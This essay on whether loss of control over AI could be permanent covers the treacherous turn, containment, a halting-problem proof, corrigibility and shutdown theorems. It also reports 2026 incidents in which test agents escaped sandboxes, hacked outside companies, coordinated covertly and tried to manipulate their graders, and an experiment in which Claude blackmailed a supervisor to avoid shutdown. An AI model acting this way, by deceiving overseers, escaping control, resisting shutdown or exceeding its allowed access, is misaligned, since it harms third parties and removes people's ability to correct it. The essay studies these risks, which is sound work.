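An AI with a reason to resist might do better to wait until it can win. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. While the AI is weak, open resistance would fail, and its makers would switch it off or retrain it. If it cooperates and passes their tests, it earns more trust and freedom. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at cooperating, so the test results improve. Once it is strong enough, it no longer needs to cooperate, and it strikes "without warning or provocation".

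If Bostrom is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of good goals. An AI that hid bad goals to avoid being corrected would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one, and people would learn the difference only when they could no longer do anything about it. A mistake that could have been fixed earlier could then become permanent.

The AI need not plan any of this from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time it can do that only by being helpful. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In another, the AI doesn't mind being terminated because it expects the programmers to build another with a similar goal. It might even malfunction deliberately to convince them they have learned something important, so that they trust the next one more.

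This last example shows a weakness in the theory. No behaviour can count as evidence against it, because good behaviour can be explained as a disguise and bad behaviour as a ploy. Researchers need other evidence, such as an understanding of the calculations inside the model. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on the prospects for such methods. He would bet strongly that they will reliably diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, but he also says they are in a race with the models' growing intelligence.

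### When switching off costs too much

People may have a working off switch for an AI and still not use it, because they depend on the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI and physical access to it, but has no other way to provide an essential service. Druzin and colleagues extend this to power grids, communications and global finance, where shutting down the AI might do enormous damage. The AI need not be hostile, and even a fairly weak one could get into this position by being useful.

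Dependence also makes people slower to act on a warning. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that an alarm is genuine. By a simple expected-harm calculation, they should shut the system down only if the harm this would prevent, were the alarm genuine, is more than a hundred times the harm the shutdown would cause. As more services rely on the AI, a shutdown does more harm, so officials will want more evidence before acting.

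Competition pushes organisations in the same direction. Amadori and colleagues report the worry that generals who insist on making decisions themselves will lose to opponents who let AI decide. They also report that an AI might deliberately make itself indispensable to the people who decide whether to switch it off. One researcher they quote, David Dalrymple, put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an "irrecoverable loss-of-control event" only 1 to 5 years away, and thought economic competition could cause that event. On that view, people could permanently lose control years before any obvious disaster.

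Even a very expensive shutdown is still possible. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that independent backup systems, staff who can do the work without AI and rehearsed procedures all make it cheaper. But these precautions cost money every year, and a competitor can save that money by dropping them. Dependence would become permanent only if people lost the knowledge and institutions needed to build an alternative. That could happen, but it would probably take a long time, and people could notice it.

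### The knowledge survives

Even if people removed every copy of a dangerous AI, engineers would still know how to build one, and everyone else would know it could be done. Druzin and colleagues contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which are hard to produce and whose manufacture can be monitored. They say AI is just code that anyone with enough computing power can run.

Training a leading model still requires a large data centre, which is hard to hide, and a group that repeated the work would know what had gone wrong the first time. But better software reduces the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so many groups may later be able to carry out a project that only a few companies can manage today.

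This argument already holds for ordinary models, since several companies independently build models of similar ability. It shows that the danger could return, but not that people could never regain control. They might succeed every time, but they would have to keep succeeding for as long as anyone could try again.

### No second attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers change the design. This method only works if people survive to investigate the failure.

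Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are the best-known proponents of the view that superintelligence would break this pattern. Engineers can test their safety methods on weaker systems, but they couldn't be sure the methods work on an AI able to overpower everyone until one existed. If the methods failed then, the people who could have learned from the mistake would be dead or powerless. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Yudkowsky concludes that strategies that depend on people "reacting to and restraining or punishing AIs" probably won't work in the long run. Druzin and colleagues contrast this with climate change, which moves slowly enough to allow some trial and error.

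This argument assumes a superintelligent AI that has goals that conflict with ours and can defeat everyone who opposes it. It also assumes that the lessons from weaker systems don't carry over. If all of these assumptions are true, it follows almost automatically that a loss of control would be permanent, so the disagreement is about whether they are true.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a terrible disaster would still fall far short of extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. But a loss of control could be permanent even if people survived. They might live comfortably and still never regain any real influence over what happened to them.

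### Would weaker failures serve as warnings?

The most common reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that there would be earlier failures to learn from. AI abilities improve gradually and unevenly, so some system would probably attempt deception or escape before it was good at either. People would catch it and correct the problem while they still could.

There is some evidence that an AI might try to prevent its own shutdown. In a 2025 experiment published by Anthropic, researchers gave the company's Claude 4 access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A patient schemer of the kind Bostrom describes would be unlikely to make a threat that was so easy to detect.

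Bostrom had already answered this objection with a hypothetical story. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, so engineers build more intelligent ones, and accidents become rarer. Everyone concludes that more intelligent AI is safer, which is true until the AI is intelligent enough to turn on them. By then the people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times, and large industries depend on continued AI development.

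Events have only partly followed his story. The blackmail test raised questions about what the model was trying to do, and an engineer could not explain its behaviour by poor judgement alone. Warnings also came from inside the industry. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He was more accurate about momentum. Industry leaders signed an open letter that year asking for a six-month pause, but no pause followed.

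Correcting failures can also conceal a problem. If a developer trains a model until its visible misbehaviour stops, the model may have better goals, or it may have learned to misbehave where nobody is looking. A warning helps only if people find the real cause and progress is slow enough for them to act on it. I think early failures are likely to be informative, but they will not by themselves make anyone stop.

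### Chips, electricity and rival AIs

An AI needs chips and electricity, and for now it needs people to maintain both. Until machines could do that maintenance, an AI would have good reason not to destroy society, because it would soon lose its own power supply. This is a strong objection to stories of sudden extinction, but a weaker one to a permanent loss of control, because an AI could get what it needed by paying people, deceiving them or continuing to be useful. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI's access to resources can grow after deployment, as operators expand its role. People have leverage as long as the AI needs them, but their own dependence on the AI makes them less willing to use that leverage.

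Rival AIs might also make it harder for a single AI to take over, and people could use some of them to hunt for rogue copies. Bostrom says his argument about acquiring resources is clearest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. An AI facing others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to seize resources, and he says the strategic complications are not fully understood.

Still, AIs built from the same models or data may fail in the same way at the same time. They might also cooperate. Bostrom suggests that agents able to change their own goals openly could do so to enforce deals with one another. A balance of power among AIs would help people only if people still controlled some of those AIs. Competition between AI-run organisations would probably increase people's dependence on AI.

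### Most losses of control would be partial

Many loss-of-control incidents would never come close to being permanent. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a scale of deviation, bounded loss and strict loss, and only strict losses are permanent. For current systems, a partial and recoverable loss is much more plausible than a permanent one.

A rare permanent loss could nevertheless matter more than all the recoverable ones. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of a permanent loss into two parts:

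P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and one catastrophe in ten is permanent. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is then 1%. Now suppose better safeguards prevent most of the recoverable catastrophes. The chance of any catastrophe falls to 2%, but 40% of those that remain are permanent. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is now 0.8%, so people are safer, even though any catastrophe that does occur is four times as likely to be permanent. A record of successful recoveries would be encouraging about the risk of permanent catastrophe, but it would be little evidence about the risk of a gradual slide into dependence, which involves no disaster to recover from.

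| Argument | What it assumes | Strongest objection | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies are hard to recall | A copy is out of reach; any AI will do | A stored copy is harmless without chips | Eradication may fail, but containment may still work |
| An AI acts before people can stop it | It plans ahead, and its goals favour resistance; strongest for superintelligence | Other goals may outweigh staying on | Good behaviour in tests is not enough to establish trust |
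| Switching off costs too much | Essential services have no substitute; any AI will do | Backups and trained staff reduce the cost | Competition discourages people from keeping backups |
| The knowledge survives | Another group has the chips and the motive; any AI will do | Large projects are hard to hide, and people can learn from the first failure | The danger can return after a successful shutdown |
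| There is no second attempt | A superintelligence has conflicting goals and can defeat everyone | Weaker failures would give warning | Warnings help only if people understand them and act in time |

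## Can a self-improving AI be kept isolated?

Copies of an AI can spread only if something carries them off the machines where it runs. So an old proposal for controlling advanced AI is to run it on computers with no connection to the outside world and let it improve itself there while people study the results. Vinge doubted that an AI that thought a million times faster than the people guarding it would stay confined. The plan has a problem even with a slower AI, because the AI is useful only if it can affect something outside its computers, and every useful output gives it a way to do so.

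### A leakproof singularity

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers, the philosopher whose case for an intelligence explosion Thorstad disputes, imagined a "leakproof" singularity, in which people create AI inside a simulated world and let it improve there with no information passing in or out. Information going in is a risk because an AI that learns about its makers could work out how to influence them. But Chalmers concluded that stopping all information from coming out would defeat the purpose, because people would have to look at the simulated world to learn anything from it, and what they saw could change what they did. He still favoured starting AI in a simulated world, because people could study the systems before giving them more contact.

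*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) defines confinement as restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software that keep it from gaining a decisive advantage over people. The strictest kind is complete disconnection, perhaps while people test whether the AI is safe. A looser kind deliberately allows some communication, as with an "oracle", an AI that can only answer questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, 2012) examines physical barriers, limits on what an oracle knows about the world, and ways of giving it harmless goals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who read its answers.

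Making an oracle's answers shorter only partly limits its influence. Suppose engineers design a machine by asking an oracle questions it can answer only with yes or no. Forty answers are enough to pick one design out of about a trillion. If the engineers then build that design without fully understanding it, the oracle has chosen what gets built.

Bostrom later listed three other ways to limit what an AI can do, summarised in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). Developers could make the AI depend on rewards that people control, give it poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Each has a drawback. For example, a superintelligence might not trust people to deliver the reward, and an AI with poor hardware and data is less useful.

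Self-improvement makes the trade-off worse. The most valuable thing a self-improving AI produces is its successor. Unless the developer releases that successor, it has paid for a data centre and has nothing to sell, but releasing it ends the isolation just as the AI becomes more capable. A sealed system would probably also improve more slowly, since self-improvement tends to stall without fresh data and outside tests. People who fear a runaway process might welcome the slower pace, but a company with competitors would not.

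### A proof that containment is impossible

If something has to leave isolation, people would want a reliable way to check that it is safe. In a paper posted in 2016 and published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can build such a check for a superintelligence. Their proof relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop.

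Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that applies the predictor to its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever and running forever if the prediction is that it will stop. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the predictor can't exist.

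Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows:

1. Assume that there is a program, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always correctly answers whether running them will harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Build a new program that first runs T on I, with no access to the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. Running T in isolation harms nobody, so the new program does harm only if it reaches the second step. It reaches that step only if T stops.
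4. Give the new program to Harm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops on input I. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
5. Harm has therefore solved the halting problem for T and I. Because T and I could be anything, it would solve the problem in every case, which Turing showed to be impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, T could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it found one that isn't the sum of two primes. To determine whether the combined program was dangerous, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1742. A good enough checker might settle that conjecture, but a perfect one would have to settle every question that anyone could put in this form.

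Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Predicting whether it will do harm is then at least as hard as the general problem. They also use a related result, Rice's theorem, to argue that no program can decide in every case whether another program is superintelligent, so people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived.

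### What the proof leaves open

The proof is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". The impossibility result depends on the second requirement. A checker could avoid approving any harmful program by approving only those it can prove harmless. It would also refuse many harmless programs, which would make the AI less useful, as isolation does.

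Engineers can also prove properties of particular programs, though no method works for all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this, giving train scheduling as an example, but they argue that such proofs work only for very restricted programs. A superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would need far more freedom.

One of their examples, the busy beaver problem, has since proved easier than they expected in one case. The problem is to find which very simple program of a given size writes the most symbols before it stops, and no program can solve it for every size. In 2016, experts believed that about 40 remaining candidates with five internal states would run forever, but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This is encouraging for hard individual cases, but a busy beaver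 program fits on a few lines, while an AI model consists of billions of numbers. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of harm to people, either, so it is unclear exactly what a checker would have to prove.

Isolation, however, doesn't require anyone to predict what a program will do. A computer with no outside connection limits every program on it in the same way. The proof assumes this in its third step, where T is harmless because it can't reach the outside world. Operators can also set a time limit that stops every program within an hour, even one that would otherwise run forever. The theorem is therefore mainly a warning about inspecting what leaves the isolated computer, especially if that is another program.

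The argument from the halting problem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, yet people use phones every day and have good reason to be confident that doing so is safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how capable the machine would be, and the halting problem adds little support for it.

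### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents, which work through long tasks on their own using software tools. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that fetched packages for them.

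According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began getting past that server's controls on 8 July and reached the public internet, where they looked for answers to their test. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into part of the company's systems, going from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol.

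Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange activity on its own network, and on 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models, but on 29 July, more than a week after the alert, it found one more version on its own computers and shut it down.

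Earlier warnings had not led anyone to stop the agents for long. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on the package server, and an internal team saw some of this activity around the time agents first reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again and had a new way to leave notes. The model behind them had trained while the old message board was running, so it may have learned the habit there.

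On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reports that researchers also found more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI agents on a German programming wiki. The agents apparently used the wiki to coordinate in May and June, and the edits went undetected until late August.

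Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. After finding the test answers, the agents studied the system that would score them and might catch them cheating, and tried to manipulate it. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm it.

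### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July, the first day of the search, Anthropic found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had been working on exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

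The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real but continued anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic security removed it. An unreleased research model broke into one company's systems but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

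In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in records that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. Each run in the four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Neither Anthropic, Irregular nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed any of the first three incidents before the July search. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents, and none of the models in the first three incidents copied itself to an outside system.

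Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' goals. In September it concluded, more harshly, that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing the task. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

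Meta confirmed a similar incident on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) says Irregular had accidentally given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a weakness in another company's service. Irregular said the cause was the same as in Anthropic's tests and that no issues remained open. Reuters does not say who discovered the intrusion, how long it lasted or what ended it. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) the company would publish a full retrospective.

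Google was the last of the four companies to confirm such incidents. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, again after mistaking real systems for part of the exercise. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers involved in late July and that Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September. Gemini stopped each time after it determined that the company was real, but how long that took is not public. *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Google said the companies suffered no damage and that it did not consider the behaviour misaligned.

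Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so this was not a failure of isolation.

### Why isolation failed in practice

The tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google were not isolated, although people thought they were. The same contractor's tests exposed all three companies, so one mistake produced failures that looked independent. OpenAI did have a barrier, but its agents broke through at an opening the company had left to make them more useful. Using a computer with no network connection would have prevented all of these intrusions. The incidents are therefore strong evidence about how AI companies isolate their models, but not about whether complete isolation can work. An AI doing research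 on its own successor would need far more tools and data than these tests provided, so a company would have more reason to leave openings.

Rare failures also add up, so a barrier that nearly always holds may not be enough for a company that runs agents constantly. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found three separate incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company that carried out 100,000 similar runs could expect about two incidents and would have an 88% chance of at least one. These estimates are rough, because repeated runs of the same test are likely to fail together and the search missed some records.

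Isolation also depends on somebody noticing when it fails. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face a week after the intrusion ended, and did so partly because Hugging Face had already investigated. Automated monitoring may not solve this problem. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact, and the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Another set of monitors, which can block actions while a model is working, reliably caught such behaviour.

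None of these incidents was a runaway process. The models were trying to complete tests that people had given them, not building better versions of themselves. OpenAI's agents left tools and data on other companies' computers, but the models kept running on OpenAI's machines, where staff could shut them down. These models were also far from superintelligent, and the Claude and Gemini models mostly got in using basic methods. The successful shutdowns do not show that people could also stop an AI that had moved its weights elsewhere.

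Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if they have the same motivations. Defenders have some advantages, since they own the hardware, can remove a connection altogether and can use their own models to search for weaknesses. But her point about motivation fits the incidents. Anthropic's research model and Gemini stopped on their own, while Opus 4.7 kept going. Even the research model's restraint may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from various points in the same test.

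## Can an AI be designed to accept being switched off?

Another approach, based on Cotra's point about motivation, is to build an AI that lets people stop it wherever it is running. This would matter most where nobody could cut the power. Some current models have interfered with shutdown in tests, although researchers dispute whether this was self-preservation or confusion about which instruction took priority.

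### What corrigibility requires

Researchers call this property corrigibility. Thorstad sets out the definition that Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong gave in a 2015 paper. A corrigible AI:

1. tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
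4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Corrigibility requires more than not resisting shutdown. If the cable to an AI's shutdown button works loose, and the AI detects the fault but carries on with its task, it isn't corrigible, even though it hasn't resisted anyone.

Soares and colleagues examined Armstrong's idea of utility indifference. A utility function gives every outcome a score, and the AI chooses whatever has the highest expected score. Armstrong proposed adding a correction to the function so that the AI expects the same score whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. Suppose a robot's work will score 100 if it stays on and 5 if someone presses the button early. The correction adds 95 if someone does, so the robot expects 100 either way. Guarding the button would lower its score by, say, 1 point and gain nothing, so the robot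 leaves the button alone.

By the same arithmetic, the robot would not spend 1 point on repairing a broken button. It therefore fails the third part of the definition and could let its off switch decay. The philosopher Thornley (2025) describes a related flaw in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. An agent of this kind behaves as if it were certain that nobody would ever shut it down, so it might start a ten-year project when people were almost sure to switch it off the following week. Thornley adds that Armstrong specified a utility function but no method of instilling it. That is a serious gap for present-day models, because developers can't write a utility function directly into the weights.

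### Interrupting an AI while it learns

Even an AI with no understanding of its off switch could learn to avoid interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), focusing on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

One of their examples is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Suppose it earns 6 points for sorting and 10 for fetching, but staff stop half of its trips outside because of rain, and a stopped trip earns nothing. Some learning methods, called on-policy, score each decision by what happened afterwards. Going outside then averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended this.

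Off-policy methods score a decision by the reward the robot could get if it made the best choices from then on. Q-learning, a well-known example, would treat the interruption as a forced change of course and still value the trip at 10, as long as staff let enough trips finish. Orseau and Armstrong proved that off-policy methods can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided the frequency of interruptions stays within limits. They also showed that Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, needs only a small change to become safely interruptible.

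The result prevents a bad habit, but it doesn't cover a system that works out from its knowledge of the world that disabling the switch would help. It also gives the robot no reason to keep the switch working. The guarantee does not automatically apply to several popular ways of training language models by trial and error, because they are on-policy.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a design that gives the machine a reason to keep its off switch. In their game, a robot has a plan that could help or harm a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

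Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the plan is worth +10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad.

So the robot defers to the person. It benefits from the switch because the person's decision, unlike a random power failure, is evidence about whether the plan is good.

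Real people make mistakes. If the person misjudges 20% of plans, good and bad alike, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.4, which is still better than acting at once. But if the robot learns more and becomes 98% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and deferring to the same person is worth only 7.76, so the robot no longer has an incentive to defer.

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time |
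|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 7.76 |

With these payoffs, the robot stops deferring to the fallible person once it is more than about 89% sure. If it is 98% sure, it defers only to someone who errs less than about 4% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. If the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot has some doubt about whether the plan is good. If the robot is certain, deferring is best only when the person never makes a mistake. The same trade-off appears when they model human error more generously than a flat 20% error rate, with most mistakes occurring when little is at stake. In some cases, such as their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, the robot plainly shouldn't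 defer.

A system that improved itself would tend to move down the table. It would become more confident as it learned, while its operators would make mistakes at the same rate, or more often as its plans became harder to judge. Eventually the operators might be in the toddler's position.

Bypassing the switch would be better for people on average if the system's confidence were justified, but the system might be overconfident. A robot that is 98% sure of its plan when the true odds are 70% acts at once, expecting a payoff of 9.4. The plan's average payoff is really 1, and deferring to the fallible person would have averaged 4.4. In this model, the overconfident machines that people most need to be able to stop have the least reason to allow it.

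Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. In their game, the person is also the robot's only source of information. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it lacked and then decide for itself.

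Better-informed operators wouldn't necessarily help either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a version in which the person and the AI can each know things the other doesn't. Even under otherwise ideal assumptions, giving more information to the person or the AI can make the AI defer to the person either more often or less often.

### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game assumes a machine that already aims at what is good for people. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers agents with any goals at all. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems that show how hard it is to combine these. (An agent "prefers" something here if it reliably chooses it.)

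Under one theorem, an agent's preferences determine whether it tampers with its shutdown button. Suppose the agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely or leave the button alone, all without giving anything up. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when it stays on, and try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen when it shuts down. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and has no objection to tampering as such.

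This result wouldn't apply to an agent with no preference either way, but Thornley's next theorem suggests that such neutrality is rare. For example, an agent that discovers facts might have a short or long run before shutdown, and find between 0 and 5 facts in either. That makes 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length, and can rank any two outcomes as better, worse or equal, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the pairs. In at least 30, it would prefer one run to the other and so have a reason to tamper with the button.

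Tampering usually requires some sacrifice, but the last theorem suggests that this would not be enough to deter a useful agent, which must be patient enough to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day with no discoveries makes no difference to it. Then it would also rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than discover 50 today and be shut down. So it would use effort that could have discovered 50 facts to keep the button unpressed instead. A more patient agent would sacrifice more, so patience makes an agent both more useful and harder to switch off.

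The theorems show that a useful agent with a working off switch must break at least one of their conditions, not that such an agent is impossible. The obvious condition to break is the assumption that the agent doesn't mind tampering, since developers could train it to dislike that. Thornley doubts that they could rely on this training. An agent that has learned not to block the button physically might still build a decoy button, enlist another agent or talk people out of pressing. Developers can't yet look inside a model and tell whether it has learned a general aversion or a list of forbidden methods. The aversion might also be too weak when the agent has unusually much to gain.

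Thorstad objects that the theorems describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something it shouldn't than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down gives an AI evidence that carrying on may be disastrous. An AI that cared about people's wishes would also count ignoring the request as bad in itself. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build AI that always does what people want, but he thinks this falls far short of building an AI that causes a catastrophe after people have emphatically told it to stop.

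Part of this reply depends on the same mechanism as the off-switch game. An AI gives less weight to a warning if it is very confident and thinks the person giving the warning is often wrong. Respect for the request itself would not weaken in this way, but developers would have to instil it, and Thornley's doubts about checking an aversion to tampering apply to it too. Thorstad doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular AI would obey.

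### An agent that is neutral about when it stops

Thornley's own proposal drops the condition that the agent can rank any two outcomes. He would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either was.

He illustrates this with an agent whose only goal is to make paper clips. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paper clip on the first day, and if it resists, it makes none that day. Either way, it makes 2 on the second day if it is still running.

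| Choice | Result if shut down after one day | Result if shut down after two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paper clip (90% chance) | 3 paper clips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paper clips (10% chance) | 2 paper clips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the average number of paper clips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run. Allowing shutdown gives one more paper clip in each column, so the agent allows it, and gives no weight to the fact that resisting would make a longer run more likely. It acts rather like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die, and who might still save for the future but wouldn't pay for a bodyguard.

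This approach is attractive because it works even if the developers have failed to give the agent good goals. It does require that the agent would have to give up something to resist shutdown, which Thornley thinks is true in almost all situations. He acknowledges that shutdown could still be blocked by accident, for example if a paper clip factory happened to be built on top of the only shutdown button, so he recommends having several ways to shut the agent down.

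To train such an agent, developers give it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so it learns to vary them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues successfully tried this on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended it to a language model and found that the trained agents behaved the same way in situations they hadn't met in training. These early results are encouraging, but none of these agents could have planned its way around a real shutdown.

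Thornley admits that his agents would be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will make another $100 the next day if it is still running. Honest work carries a 1% risk of shutdown before then, and theft carries a 99% risk. Honest work is therefore worth about $100 on average and theft about $3. But the agent steals, because theft brings in an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people could then shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft, repeating this until it behaved sensibly. That is a good answer if the damage is repairable, but not if the reckless act is publishing a dangerous model's weights.

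The agent might also prepare to resist shutdown. In another of Thornley's cases, it can build a robot that will fight its shutdown, but only if a coin toss makes staying on profitable. Building the robot raises the agent's average earnings in the longer runs from $2.50 to about $3.33, so the agent builds it if doing so is free. Thornley expects such preparations to use resources and to be easy to spot, because these agents would choose the method that uses the fewest resources and have little reason to hide it.

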